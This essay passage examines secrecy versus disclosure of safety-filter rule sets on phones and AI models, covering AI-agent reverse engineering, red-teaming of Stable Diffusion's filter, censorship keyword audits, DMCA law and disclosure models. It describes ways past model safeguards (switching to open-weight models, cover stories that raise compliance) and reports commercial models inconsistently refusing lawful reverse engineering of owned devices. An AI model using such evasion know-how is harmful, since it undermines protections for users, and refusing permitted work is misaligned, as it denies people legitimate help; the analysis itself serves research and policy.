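| Limit on what an assistant generates | The phone's owner | Hardly | Yes |
| Parental control | The child who uses the phone | A little, but control over settings and apps matters more | Only by installing an app or borrowing another device |
| Guard on an agent | The author of a web page, advert or message that the agent reads | Somewhat | No, unless the owner is the one who wants the guard gone |

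A recipient who disables the blur on her own phone exposes only herself to the pictures. The 2025 finding about SafetyCore is therefore more serious because a sender could learn from an extracted copy than because an owner could alter it. A sender can't alter the classifier on someone else's phone, but he can test a picture on his own copy before sending it, and secrecy would have made that harder.

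Scammers have the most to gain from a copy of the model, since one script that gets past it can work on thousands of people. They can't make a victim's phone use a weaker model, but they may be able to talk the victim into ignoring the warning. Google's *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* says that when Chrome's on-device model flags a notification, the user can still view it and can allow future ones from the same website. Vendors have to offer this choice because the model is sometimes wrong. Keeping the model secret doesn't protect a user who already trusts the scammer.

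Limits on generation are the hardest rules to defend, because the phone's owner can use another model instead of breaking them. In July, Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* that Google had released a version of Gemma 4 adapted to the chip in its Pixel phones, so that apps can use the model offline. An owner whose built-in assistant refuses a request can install an app that runs a less strict open model. Keeping the assistant's rules secret then protects little beyond whatever it can do that the best open model of its size can't. The limits are still worth having for the many people who don't want harmful output and would be upset to get it.

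This could change if a phone came with a model much more capable than any open one. The owner would then have no good substitute, so a way past the filter would be worth more, both to the owner and to someone who wanted to publish it.

With parental controls, the phone's owner and its user are different people. A parent who decides which apps the child can install can also prevent the child from switching to another model. Secrecy has some value because a child who knows the forbidden words can write around them, but most children will learn the words by trying the filter or from friends. The parent has a good reason to want to know the rules, because a filter for self-harm, for example, may also stop a teenager from finding help.

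An agent's guard has an advantage over the other rules because part of what it enforces comes from the user. An attacker may know that the guard stops payments to anyone the user hasn't named, but he doesn't know whom this user has named or what the agent is doing when it reaches his web page. The rule therefore works even if he has read it, as Kerckhoffs wanted. The classifier that applies the rule is weaker, because an attacker with a copy on his own phone could look for a page that makes it misjudge what the user authorised.

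### Cheap reverse engineering

All these people first need to extract the model and its threshold from the phone, unless they only want to query the filter there. Extraction used to require rare skills. Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* that vendors have long relied on this difficulty, which they did not create, because it gave them time before outsiders understood their products.

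AI agents abruptly became much better at analyzing compiled programs in 2026. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) introduced SRE-Bench, a test in which agents must work out what a compiled program does from its machine code, without the programmer's original text. The agents hadn't seen the programs in training. Mandel and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully solved only 4% of the tasks. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9%, at about $13.50 per program, although its safeguards led to some refusals. A version without them reached 88.0% with one attempt per task and 99.2% with up to four.

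In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with human analysts on two small programs. They scored understanding of each program out of seven and ran every model five times. As far as the statistical test could show, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were at most one point worse than the best human group on both programs, and they worked much faster. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves.

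The agents also worked differently from people, who returned to the same parts of a program again and again. The strongest agents collected code from all over the program and rarely looked back, which needs a lot of working memory. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that, depending on the type of program, between 1.9% and 39.1% were too large for a model that can take in a million tokens at once. Phone software can be large too, so results on small programs may exaggerate what an agent can do with a whole operating system. But someone looking for a filter needs to understand only the part of the system that loads and applies it.

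Hobbyists took up these methods quickly. By October, a project that connects coding agents to reverse-engineering software had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub, according to InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026). Mandel and colleagues compare two attempts to reconstruct a video game's code. A group of enthusiasts needed nearly two years for a *Legend of Zelda* game. In 2026, one developer directing many agents reproduced 99% of the functions of a *Call of Duty* game in about three months, using more than 600 billion tokens. The comparison is rough because the games differ.

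### The companies' restrictions

In November, Koebler's *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (2026) reported that users of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex were getting refusals, warnings and account restrictions. One person who had reverse-engineered Samsung televisions reported losing an OpenAI account for "cyber abuse". OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that the company doesn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and that it was fixing the problem.

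Koebler objects that the restrictions stop people from repairing devices that manufacturers have abandoned, or from removing advertising from televisions they own. He sees them as large technology companies protecting other large companies. Security is another reason for caution, because an agent that can explain a program can often find its flaws too. Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release in April because of such risks. A request to study one's own television is hard to tell from a request to study somebody else's.

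Mandel and colleagues find that the refusals are inconsistent and don't take into account whether the user owns the device. They describe a man who wanted to remove Amazon's software from his own tablet. Claude stopped helping, so he finished the job with Chinese open-weight models. One of these, GLM-5.3, was only about four months behind the leading American models on cybersecurity tests, according to a US government centre. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 refused openly harmful tasks but complied with 64% of those that came with a plausible cover story.

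Restrictions on commercial models will therefore delay novices more than experts. Keeping a rule set secret depends more on delaying experts, since one persistent expert can publish it for everyone.

### Shorter time to exposure

Suppose a vendor issues a substantially new rule set every T days, and the fastest reader needs r days to recover and publish each one. Outsiders then know the current rules for a fraction 1 − r/T of the time, or never if r is longer than T.

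| New rules every | Share of time exposed if reading takes 30 days | Share if reading takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0% | 93% |
| 60 days | 50% | 97% |
| 150 days | 80% | 99% |

If outsiders can read the rules with less effort, a vendor that takes five months to change them loses little, because outsiders would have known them most of the time anyway. A vendor that retrains its model every month, as a good scam detector might need, loses the most. Frequent changes still help against a scammer who doesn't bother to get the latest copy.

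Cheaper reverse engineering also affects rules that nobody had bothered to read. Germany's list of websites stayed secret for about nine years, although working out its format took only two evenings. When an AI agent can do such work for the price of a lunch, a vendor can no longer count on people's lack of interest to keep its rules secret.

Even after a trained model's weights are published, though, somebody has to run enough examples through it to describe what it blocks. An AI agent can also write and sort those examples, but a person has to decide which mistakes matter. A model with 2 billion weights may therefore be public for months before anyone notices which harmless messages it blocks.

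## What outsiders found in hidden rules, and whether the law lets them look

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 for anyone to run on their own computer. It came with a safety filter, but the developers didn't say what the filter blocked. Outsiders worked this out in about seven weeks and found no rule against violence.

People have been reading hidden rules for more than 20 years, and they have often found mistakes, or choices that the vendor hadn't announced. Whether American law allows them to look depends largely on how the vendor hid the rules.

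### Seventeen unnamed concepts in Stable Diffusion

The filter checks each picture before the user sees it. A separate model called CLIP turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. CLIP can also turn text into embeddings, and its makers trained it to give a picture and its caption similar ones. The filter compares the picture's embedding with 17 stored embeddings, each made from a word or phrase that the developers considered sensitive. If the picture's embedding is too similar to any of them, the filter blacks out the picture.

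It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which for two embeddings a and b is

a·b / (|a| |b|).

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of the two embeddings. If embeddings had only two numbers, a picture at (4, 3) and a concept at (3, 4) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A picture at (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0 to the same concept.

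Anyone could read the filter's code, but it contained only the 17 embeddings, not the words behind them. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, treated the embeddings as a kind of hash and recovered the words with a dictionary attack, the method that works on hashed word lists such as Copilot's. They matched 15 of the 17 exactly and came very close on the other two. An embedding hides a word less well than a good hash does, because a guess that is nearly right gets a high similarity score instead of an unrelated hash value.

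All 17 concepts concerned sex or nudity. In the team's tests, the filter let through violent pictures, including some of children. The filter also had three "special care" concepts, all describing children. When a picture resembled one of them, the filter became stricter, but only by lowering the thresholds for the 17 sexual concepts, so this did nothing about violence.

The team also found that the filter blocked harmless pictures. When they asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts, but it blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts. The test was small, but nobody would have predicted the result from reading the list of concepts, so auditors need to test such a filter on actual images as well as read its list.

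The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content, and acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. The researchers accepted the reason but thought the disadvantages outweighed it. People who built apps on Stable Diffusion couldn't tell that they needed a separate check for violence.

After the paper came out, the team learned that a plain list of the concepts was already public, in a code repository belonging to LAION, a group that publishes AI training data. The developers hadn't mentioned it when a user asked them directly about the hidden concepts. The list confirmed that the attack had worked, but it had five special concepts where Stable Diffusion used three, so anyone relying on it alone would have got the filter slightly wrong.

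### Keyword lists in Chinese chat programs

Chat programs in China have long shipped lists of forbidden words to their users' computers. TOM-Skype, a Chinese version of Skype, downloaded an encrypted list and checked messages against it. Researchers including Jeffrey Knockel and Jedidiah Crandall, then at the University of New Mexico, reverse-engineered the program and recovered the list. Working with Citizen Lab, they did the same for another program, Sina UC, and downloaded each new version of both lists for more than a year. This let them see when a company added words and compare the dates with the news.

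Their 2013 study covered more than 4,000 keywords, of which the two programs shared only about 3%. If the government had been handing companies a single list, the overlap should have been much larger. Researchers have since concluded, as Citizen Lab's *Engrave Danger* (2021) states, that Chinese companies have to develop their own lists. Nobody could have established this by studying one program or by testing a few words that journalists already suspected.

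Microsoft, which owned Skype, changed its Chinese partner in November 2013. The monitoring group GreatFire reported that the new version no longer filtered messages.

### Half a million test engravings

Apple engraves short messages on some of its products and rejects messages that contain certain words. The check runs on Apple's servers, so outsiders can't read the list of rejected words and have to test one message at a time.

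In May and June 2021, Citizen Lab tested 505,902 terms against Apple's rules in six regions, about three million tests in all. The terms came from lists recovered from Chinese apps and from public software projects. When Apple rejected a term, Citizen Lab removed characters from both ends until only the part that triggered the rejection was left, much as others had isolated antivirus signatures. It then ran a few more tests to determine whether the rule also applied inside longer words. For example, a rule against "poo" also blocks "spoon" if it matches parts of words.

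The tests found 1,105 rules, of which 1,045 applied in mainland China. Most rules in the other regions concerned sex, profanity or slurs, but 458 of the mainland rules were political. Apple also applied 174 of these in Hong Kong and 29 in Taiwan. Customers in Hong Kong couldn't engrave "freedom of the press", and customers in Taiwan couldn't engrave "Falun Gong", the name of a religious movement banned in mainland China. Citizen Lab knew of no law in Taiwan that could justify the political rules there. It found no political rules in Japan, Canada or the United States.

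Some entries had no obvious purpose. Apple blocked the names of ten people surnamed Zhang, most of whom had no clear political significance. It also blocked the address of a fan site that had been offline since 2005, and insults aimed at an online game's customer-service staff. Citizen Lab found these entries within long runs of keywords that also appeared in other companies' lists, and concluded that Apple had copied from those lists or related ones.

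The researchers compared the odds of such runs occurring by chance to those of rolling 50 dice and getting at least 47 sixes, about 3 × 10⁻³³. The figure is only an illustration, because two lists on the same subject will share words for reasons other than chance. The dead fan site is better evidence, since Apple had no reason to come up with it independently.

Apple also blocked "Nazi" in Canada but not in the United States, because the word was on a French list that Apple used in both France and Canada. A customer reported that Apple had rejected the word "banner", which matched a racial slur because the filter treats the letter E as optional and a double N as a single one.

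Apple replied that it curated the rules largely by hand, that they depended on local law, and that no third party or government had been involved. Citizen Lab repeated the tests in February 2022 and found that the political rules were gone in Taiwan but not in Hong Kong. Apple didn't answer a second letter before the follow-up appeared. Publication probably led to the correction in Taiwan, though Apple didn't confirm the reason.

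For the follow-up, the researchers added Siri's profanity list and found further rules in every region. The list contained no political terms, so the political rules for engravings went beyond ordinary profanity filtering.

Testing can show that a rule exists, but it can't rule out others. Citizen Lab tested terms drawn largely from Chinese lists, so it was more likely to find Chinese rules than English ones. It points out that if the filter had run on the customer's device, researchers could have read its complete list. An audit can therefore be more thorough when the vendor puts its rules on a phone, even if it never meant anyone to see them.

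A complete list still wouldn't cover decisions that staff make. In 2020 a customer in Hong Kong ordered an engraving with a pro-democracy slogan, and the automatic filter accepted it. An Apple employee then phoned to say that "higher-ups" had not approved the engraving. The customer said Apple refused to discuss it by email.

### Lists of blocked websites

Programs that block websites raised the same questions in the 1990s, because parents, schools and libraries bought them without being able to see what they blocked. Cyber Patrol was one of the best known. In March 2000 two programmers, Eddy Jansson in Sweden and Matthew Skala in Canada, published an account of how they had reverse-engineered it, along with software that displayed its hidden list. The software could also reveal the parents' password, so it could help children get around Cyber Patrol as well as help critics examine it.

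Cyber Patrol's maker, a subsidiary of the toy company Mattel, sued within days in a federal court in Boston. Jansson and Skala settled and handed over their rights in the work. Copies were already on other websites, and the people who ran those sites were unsure whether the court's order against further distribution applied to them.

Australia's communications regulator kept a secret list of prohibited web pages and supplied it to makers of filtering software. In March 2009, WikiLeaks published what it said was this list, which had about 2,400 addresses. Besides illegal material, it included poker sites, legal pornography, some Wikipedia pages and the websites of a tour operator and a Queensland dentist. The communications minister said the document wasn't the regulator's list, though the two shared some addresses. He later explained that hackers had once placed illegal material on the dentist's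 site.

If that explanation is right, the original entry was justified, but nobody removed it once the dentist's site was clean. Germany's hashed list also had outdated entries. The Australian mistakes mattered more because the government was then planning to make internet providers block prohibited pages for everyone. It dropped the plan in 2012.

### The American ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally forbids people to bypass the technical locks that copyright holders put on their works (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023). A list of blocked websites can be a copyrighted work, and encryption can be such a lock, so someone who decrypts the list may break the law even if quoting from it afterwards would be legal.

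The Act has some permanent exceptions, including one for making programs work together. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. People who want an exemption have to provide evidence that the ban is preventing, or probably will prevent, lawful uses of a particular kind of work. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Register decides by the preponderance of the evidence, so the case for an exemption has to be stronger than the case against it.

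A temporary exemption covers only getting past the lock. Section 1201 separately forbids distributing tools made for that purpose, and the Librarian of Congress can't lift that prohibition. An auditor with an exemption is allowed to decrypt a list but might not be allowed to share the program used to do it.

### The blocklist exemption, 2000 to 2006

The first round, in 2000, produced only two exemptions, and one was for lists of websites blocked by filtering software. The Copyright Office accepted that people wanted to criticise the lists and usually couldn't see them without breaking the encryption.

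The exemption survived the second round in 2003, largely because of evidence from Seth Finkelstein, a programmer who had decrypted several filters. Makers of filtering software argued that critics could look up individual addresses on the companies' own websites, but the Register decided that this was not enough to study a whole list. Citizen Lab later faced the same limitation with Apple's engravings. The new version excluded lists that only protected computers from damage or blocked unwanted email, such as antivirus signatures and spam filters.

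The exemption for reading blocklists lapsed in 2006 because the Register found that its supporters had offered no new facts. They relied on the evidence from 2003 and argued that the exemption had done no harm, but the rules required them to prove their case again for the next three years. The Register didn't find that reading blocklists had become harmful or unnecessary.

The Copyright Office has since introduced a short renewal procedure that lets supporters rely on earlier evidence unless someone raises a serious objection. The blocklist exemption might have survived under that procedure, but anyone who wants it back now has to propose it as a new exemption.

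### Edelman v. N2H2

Benjamin Edelman, a researcher at Harvard, tested individual sites against web filters and found thousands that he thought the filters blocked wrongly. He then wanted to decrypt the full block list of N2H2, a company that sold filters to schools and libraries, and to publish the list and the software he would use to decrypt it.

The 2000 exemption was in force, but it didn't cover sharing the software or protect him from a claim that he had broken N2H2's licence, which forbade reverse engineering. In July 2002 the American Civil Liberties Union sued on his behalf, asking for a ruling that the plan was legal before he carried it out.

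A federal judge in Boston dismissed the case in April 2003. He found in a brief order that Edelman had no constitutional interest strong enough to outweigh N2H2's right to protect its property. Because the case ended early, the court never examined how the exemption, the ban on tools and the licence interacted. Researchers who wanted to publish a decrypted list still faced the same legal risk.

### The AI research decision of 2024

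The next attempt to get legal protection for reading hidden rules in AI systems began when Jonathan Weiss petitioned to exempt research into bias in generative AI models. Supporters, including the security company HackerOne and a group of academics, wanted to widen the exemption to research on AI trustworthiness in general, covering problems such as discrimination and harmful output.

The security community had already won an exemption for good-faith security research in 2015, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. But the supporters weren't sure it covered a model that discriminates without having a security flaw. The same doubt applies to filters on phones. A filter that rejects mainstream news may not be a security problem, though a weakness like the one in Cylance's antivirus classifier clearly is.

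The opponents included the two bodies that license the CSS and AACS protection on films. They feared that the exemption could extend to disc players and televisions, since manufacturers were adding AI to both. The US Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of the research. The NTIA, a government agency the Copyright Office must consult, supported enabling the research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the NTIA favoured an exemption modelled on the one for security research.

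The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption from section 1201. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) calls the research socially important and probably lawful under copyright. But the obstacles researchers had described came from online services such as ChatGPT, which limited requests and could close accounts. An exemption wouldn't make a company reopen an account. The Office also thought the research probably didn't break section 1201, including when someone wrote a prompt to get past a model's safeguards.

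Suzy Wilson, a senior official at the Copyright Office, told reporters that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Some supporters were fairly pleased. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning "actually good news" because it clarified that common testing techniques don't by themselves violate the section.

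That clarification doesn't cover someone who decrypts a filter on a phone. Supporters proposed wording that would have covered phones and operating systems, but they gave no examples of research on such devices, so the Office limited its analysis to online services. The supporters also cited research on downloadable models, but no case in which section 1201 had hindered it. According to one study they relied on, researchers preferred these models because no company could close a researcher's account for testing them.

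The legal obstacles on a phone are almost the reverse of those on a server. A vendor can't stop owners from running a filter on their own phones, but section 1201 may forbid reading the rules if the vendor has encrypted them. No court has decided how the section applies to an AI filter's rule set, so the table gives the likely position, based on the law's wording and the Office's 2024 reasoning.

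| How the vendor keeps the rules | How an outsider learns them | Likely position under section 1201 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain files, like Apple's prompts in 2024 | Opens the files | No violation, because there is no lock |
| On a server, or hidden on the phone | Tests inputs and notes the verdicts | Probably no violation, though the terms of service may forbid it |
| Hashes or embeddings | Guesses words and compares the results | Unclear, because guessing doesn't unlock the file but a vendor could call the hashing an access control |
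| Encrypted files, like Apple's filters in 2025 | Decrypts them | Probably a violation, unless an exception or exemption applies |

Even light encryption can therefore help a vendor after someone has broken it, because it makes a cautious university researcher ask for legal advice. An anonymous hobbyist may not care about the legal risk, and an attacker who never publishes anything is unlikely to be sued.

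Besides Section 1201, researchers worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access to computers. The Justice Department's charging policy for the Act makes allowance for good-faith security research, but HackerOne (2025) complained that the policy didn't explicitly cover tests of AI systems for other kinds of harm. The risk is mainly to people who test a company's servers, since someone examining their own phone already has permission to use it.

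### The next round of exemptions

The Copyright Office ended its 2024 analysis by suggesting that Congress might act and inviting AI researchers to return in the next round if they could show that section 1201 was hindering them. That round is now under way and will decide the exemptions for October 2027 to October 2030.

Proposals for new exemptions were due by 24 August 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October that it had grouped them into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. Supporters can then reply until 22 March.

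The Office also plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition and must go through the full process. The exemption for security research should therefore continue. *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, by Blaze and Bellovin, is one of the requests to renew it.

Apple's encrypted filters would have been useful evidence in 2024 had they been known. The Office said it lacked examples of safety rules that are on a researcher's own device and are protected by encryption rather than an account. Supporters would still need to show that section 1201 had made researchers hold back. The Apple case doesn't show this, because the researcher who decrypted the filters went ahead. Other cases are hard to document because people who drop a project on legal advice seldom publish anything about it.

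### Testing and decompiling in the European Union

EU law gives people a firmer right to test a program. Under the Software Directive of 2009, anyone entitled to use a copy may observe, study and test how it works to understand the ideas behind it, as long as they do so while using it normally. A licence can't take this right away, so the owner of a phone could run thousands of sentences through its filter even if the licence forbade testing.

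Decompiling a program, or turning its machine code back into something people can read, is more restricted. The directive allows it when it is indispensable for making another program work with the first one. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice added that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it runs. A buyer could argue that wrongly blocking news is such an error, but the vendor could answer that the filter was working as intended. Neither ground clearly covers an outsider who wants to check a filter for political bias.

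EU law also protects digital locks, with different rules for programs than for other works. A filter's code is a program, but its word list may count as a database or an ordinary text, so decrypting the code could have different legal consequences from decrypting the list, even if the vendor stores both in the same file.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than American law by requiring some companies to give researchers data. To study risks such as harm to public debate, researchers approved by a national regulator can request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A social network, for example, might have to hand over data on how it moderates posts. The law was written for services that spread or search for content, so it probably doesn't require a phone maker to reveal which words its offline assistant won't write.

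## Whether disclosure helps attackers more than auditors

Outsiders who want to read a hidden rule set need skill and may take a legal risk. A vendor could remove both obstacles by publishing the rules. Most vendors don't, because they expect people who want to evade a rule to gain more from reading it than auditors would. Whether vendors are right depends on the rule, and several models help identify the conditions that matter.

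### The two arguments

The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure each rest on three premises, all of them open to a serious objection.

| Case | Premise | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People evade a rule more easily once they have read it | This is true of a word list but less so of a classifier, and an attacker can test either on his own phone |
| Secrecy | Many attackers will read the rule only if the vendor publishes it | One person can extract it and publish it for everyone |
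| Secrecy | The extra evasion does more harm than auditors' corrections do good | Vendors have published no measurement of either |
| Disclosure | Outsiders find errors that the vendor has missed | They can find many of these errors by testing, without the rules |
| Disclosure | The vendor corrects the errors that outsiders report | Corrections can take months, and attackers can use the same reports in the meantime |
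| Disclosure | Determined attackers can get the rules anyway | Many attackers are not determined, and secrecy may stop them |

A vendor's preference for secrecy is weak evidence that disclosure would help attackers more than auditors. Law professor Peter Swire notes that a company may keep something secret to protect its systems or to stay ahead of its competitors (Cybersecurity Wiki, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*). In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), he also argued that companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more than is best for society.

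### Swire's model

In 2004 Swire published a model of when the security experts' maxim "there is no security through obscurity" applies and when the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" does. In a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list, he said he was asking how far Kerckhoffs's assumption about ciphers can be generalised.

According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the model depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases:

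| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Swire's 2001 draft uses a pit covered by leaves to explain how secrecy affects attackers. A trespasser who has never seen the pit will probably fall in. Anyone who gets past it, or hears somebody else fall, knows where it is and can tell others. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers seldom try, learn little from each attempt and can't share what they learn. The defender can also restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones.

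Popular software meets none of the conditions on the attackers' side. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. An attacker with one copy takes a large risk, but an attacker with many copies can keep trying until one attempt works. Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, objected that one copy is enough, since its owner can run it as often as he likes. Swire replied that this isn't possible when the program runs on somebody else's system. That reply holds for a filter on a vendor's server but not for the same filter on a phone, where Aitel's objection applies.

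A safety filter has to block text at once, so users notice and can learn something about its rules each time they trigger it. When an anti-cheat rule leads to a ban weeks later, players can trigger it many times in the meantime without learning anything about it.

The model therefore implies that disclosure helps attackers most when a defence is unusual and they have rarely tested it. The effect is harder to judge when a rule seldom changes. Attackers have plenty of time to learn such a rule by trial and error, which makes secrecy less useful, but if they haven't learned it, publication gives them an advantage that lasts until the next change. Germany's list of websites stayed secret for about nine years and changed little from month to month, so readers learned a great deal at once when it was published.

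Disclosure helps defenders little when an organisation can identify its own people and order them to fix a problem, as an army can. It helps much more when many independent users need the information and nobody can inform only the well-meaning ones. App developers who build on a phone's AI model are in this position, because Apple can't tell all of them what its filter blocks without attackers finding out too.

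The model needs an estimate of how much attackers learn from each attempt. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) objects that this estimate is harder to make than Swire allows, and that defenders make bad decisions when they guess too low, for example by assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed in a comment that the estimate is often hard to make. It is harder now, because a vendor that based its estimate on the skills of human reverse engineers in 2025 would have to revise it for the AI agents of 2026.

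### Anderson's equivalence argument

In 2002 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, proved that under certain assumptions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. His paper *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* starts from models of how software becomes more reliable with testing. After t hours of testing and repair, a large program fails at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code.

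Suppose K is 1 and testers with access to a program's source code have spent 10,000 hours testing it. An attacker who also has the source will find a flaw about once every 10,000 hours. If the attacker loses access but the testers keep it, and this makes flaws five times as hard for him to find, he will need about 50,000 hours to find one.

But if the testers had also worked without the source, their 10,000 hours would have been worth only 2,000. An attacker with the source would then find a flaw every 2,000 hours. Without it he would need five times as long, which is 10,000 hours again. If λ is the factor by which secrecy makes flaws harder to find, the failure rate is

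K / (λ × t/λ) = K/t,

and λ cancels out. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between three and five for mature software.

The result needs several assumptions:

- The program has enough flaws for statistics to apply.
- The flaws are independent of one another and follow the same distribution.
- Testers and attackers find them at random.
- The vendor repairs each flaw as soon as somebody finds it.

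Most of the testing must also take place under the same conditions that attackers face. A vendor's employees can read the source, but Anderson expects tens of thousands of outside testers to contribute far more work in total. If the company's own staff do most of the testing on a filter, secrecy slows attackers more than it slows testers.

Anderson meant the theorem to draw attention to how its assumptions fail in real products, and several of those failures matter for safety rules.

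Repairs take time. Apple needed about five months to protect its filters against a reported evasion method, and attackers could have used the method during that time. Anderson also describes giving a vendor advance notice of a flaw and the vendor spending the whole notice period arguing about which department was to blame.

Flaws can also be related. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had existed for roughly 20 years with little outside attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology lost most of its value. A classifier's mistakes may be related in the same way. One overly generous exception in Cylance's product let many different malicious files through. When flaws are related, a long period without reported attacks is weak evidence that a secret rule is strong.

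The most serious problem arises when a system has a very large number of rare flaws. Anderson imagines a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who needs only one will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is only 0.1%. If publication made every flaw five times as easy to find, the attacker would need 200 hours, while the defender's chance of finding the same flaw would rise only to about 0.5%. A language filter is likely to have this problem because people can phrase a forbidden request in countless ways.

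The argument that disclosure favours attackers applies only to gaps in a filter. When a filter blocks harmless text, attackers usually gain nothing from knowing about it, but the people whose text it blocks can get the error corrected. The same published rules can therefore favour attackers who are looking for gaps and auditors who are looking for wrongful blocks.

### The price of opacity

Swire and Anderson consider what attackers and defenders can find out. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study how people change their behaviour when they have to guess a rule, and show that secrecy can make a classifier less accurate.

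The main example is a bank that decides who gets a loan. Suppose, with invented figures, that only applicants with a score of at least 60 will repay, and that anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points, for example by taking out extra credit cards. A bank that expects this sets the cutoff at 70. If everybody knows the cutoff, every decision is correct, because applicants between 60 and 69 raise their scores to 70 and get the loan, while applicants below 60 can't reach it.

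If the bank keeps the bar secret and applicants guess that it is 65, those between 60 and 64 improve only to 65, and those between 65 and 69 don't change anything. The bank refuses all of them, although all would have repaid. If applicants guess 75 instead, those between 60 and 64 think the bar is out of reach and don't try, so the bank still wrongly refuses them.

Let f be the bank's classifier and f̂ (read "f-hat") the applicants' estimate of it. The error err(f, f̂) is the probability that the bank decides a case wrongly when applicants respond to f̂. The price of opacity is

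err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

A positive price means that the bank would make fewer mistakes if it published the classifier.

Let E be the group of people who get a different decision from f depending on whether they respond to f or to f̂. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price is positive if

P(E) > 2 err(f\*, f\*) + 2ε₁.

Here f\* is the best classifier available when everyone knows the rule, and ε₁ is how much worse the bank's classifier does under the same condition. The right-hand side is therefore twice the error rate the bank's classifier would have if it were public.

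Secrecy changes the decision for everyone in E, but it can correct only the decisions that the public classifier would have got wrong, so the share of corrections can't exceed that classifier's error rate. If E's share of the population is more than twice that error rate, secrecy must introduce more errors than it corrects. For example, if a public classifier is wrong about 6% of people and secrecy changes the result for 14%, at most 6% can be corrections and at least 8% are new mistakes, so the overall error rises by at least two percentage points.

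Ghalme and colleagues then used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online lending platform, to simulate how applicants would respond. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few earlier decisions, and still by about four when each had seen 4,096. Applicants who knew few other borrowers did worst because they had the least to learn from. The researchers also constructed a case in which secrecy made the classifier more accurate.

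No real borrower changed an application in this experiment, and the classifier was designed for people who know the rule. The result also depends on cheating being difficult. If anyone could raise their score by 40 points with no effort, nearly everybody would pass once the bank published its cutoff, and the bank would have no good place to set it.

This limits how far the theorem applies to safety filters. A scammer can replace a forbidden word with no effort, so publishing a word list gives the vendor no such advantage. Publishing a rule can give that advantage if only legitimate senders can easily satisfy it. For example, if a scam filter trusted messages from companies that had verified their identity, a bank would benefit from knowing this, while a scammer would still have to obtain a false identity.

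### An example with invented figures

The decision to publish can be reduced to a comparison of two amounts. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose 1,000 people a year are capable of evading a filter and want to. A share q of them would extract the rules even if the vendor kept them secret, so publication makes no difference to them. Each of the others does d additional units of harm after reading the published rules. Auditors who can read the rules get errors corrected that would otherwise have cost users 1,000 units. The net benefit of publication is then

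1,000 − 1,000 × (1 − q) × d.

| Share who would extract the rules anyway (q) | Hard to evade even once read (d = 0.5) | Easier once read (d = 4) | Much easier once read (d = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +500 | −3,000 | −19,000 |
| 50% | +750 | −1,000 | −9,000 |
| 75% | +875 | 0 | −4,000 |
| 90% | +950 | +600 | −1,000 |
| 98% | +990 | +920 | +600 |

With d = 4, the vendor should keep the rules secret if q is below 75% and publish them if q is higher. If reading the rules makes them much easier to evade, q has to exceed 95% before publication is worthwhile. If reading them hardly helps people evade them, publication is better even when nobody would have extracted them.

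A single leak can move a vendor from the top row of the table to the bottom, because attackers can then read the rules without extracting them. AI agents that make reverse engineering easier have a similar but more gradual effect. However, someone who extracts the rules without sharing them does not help other attackers.

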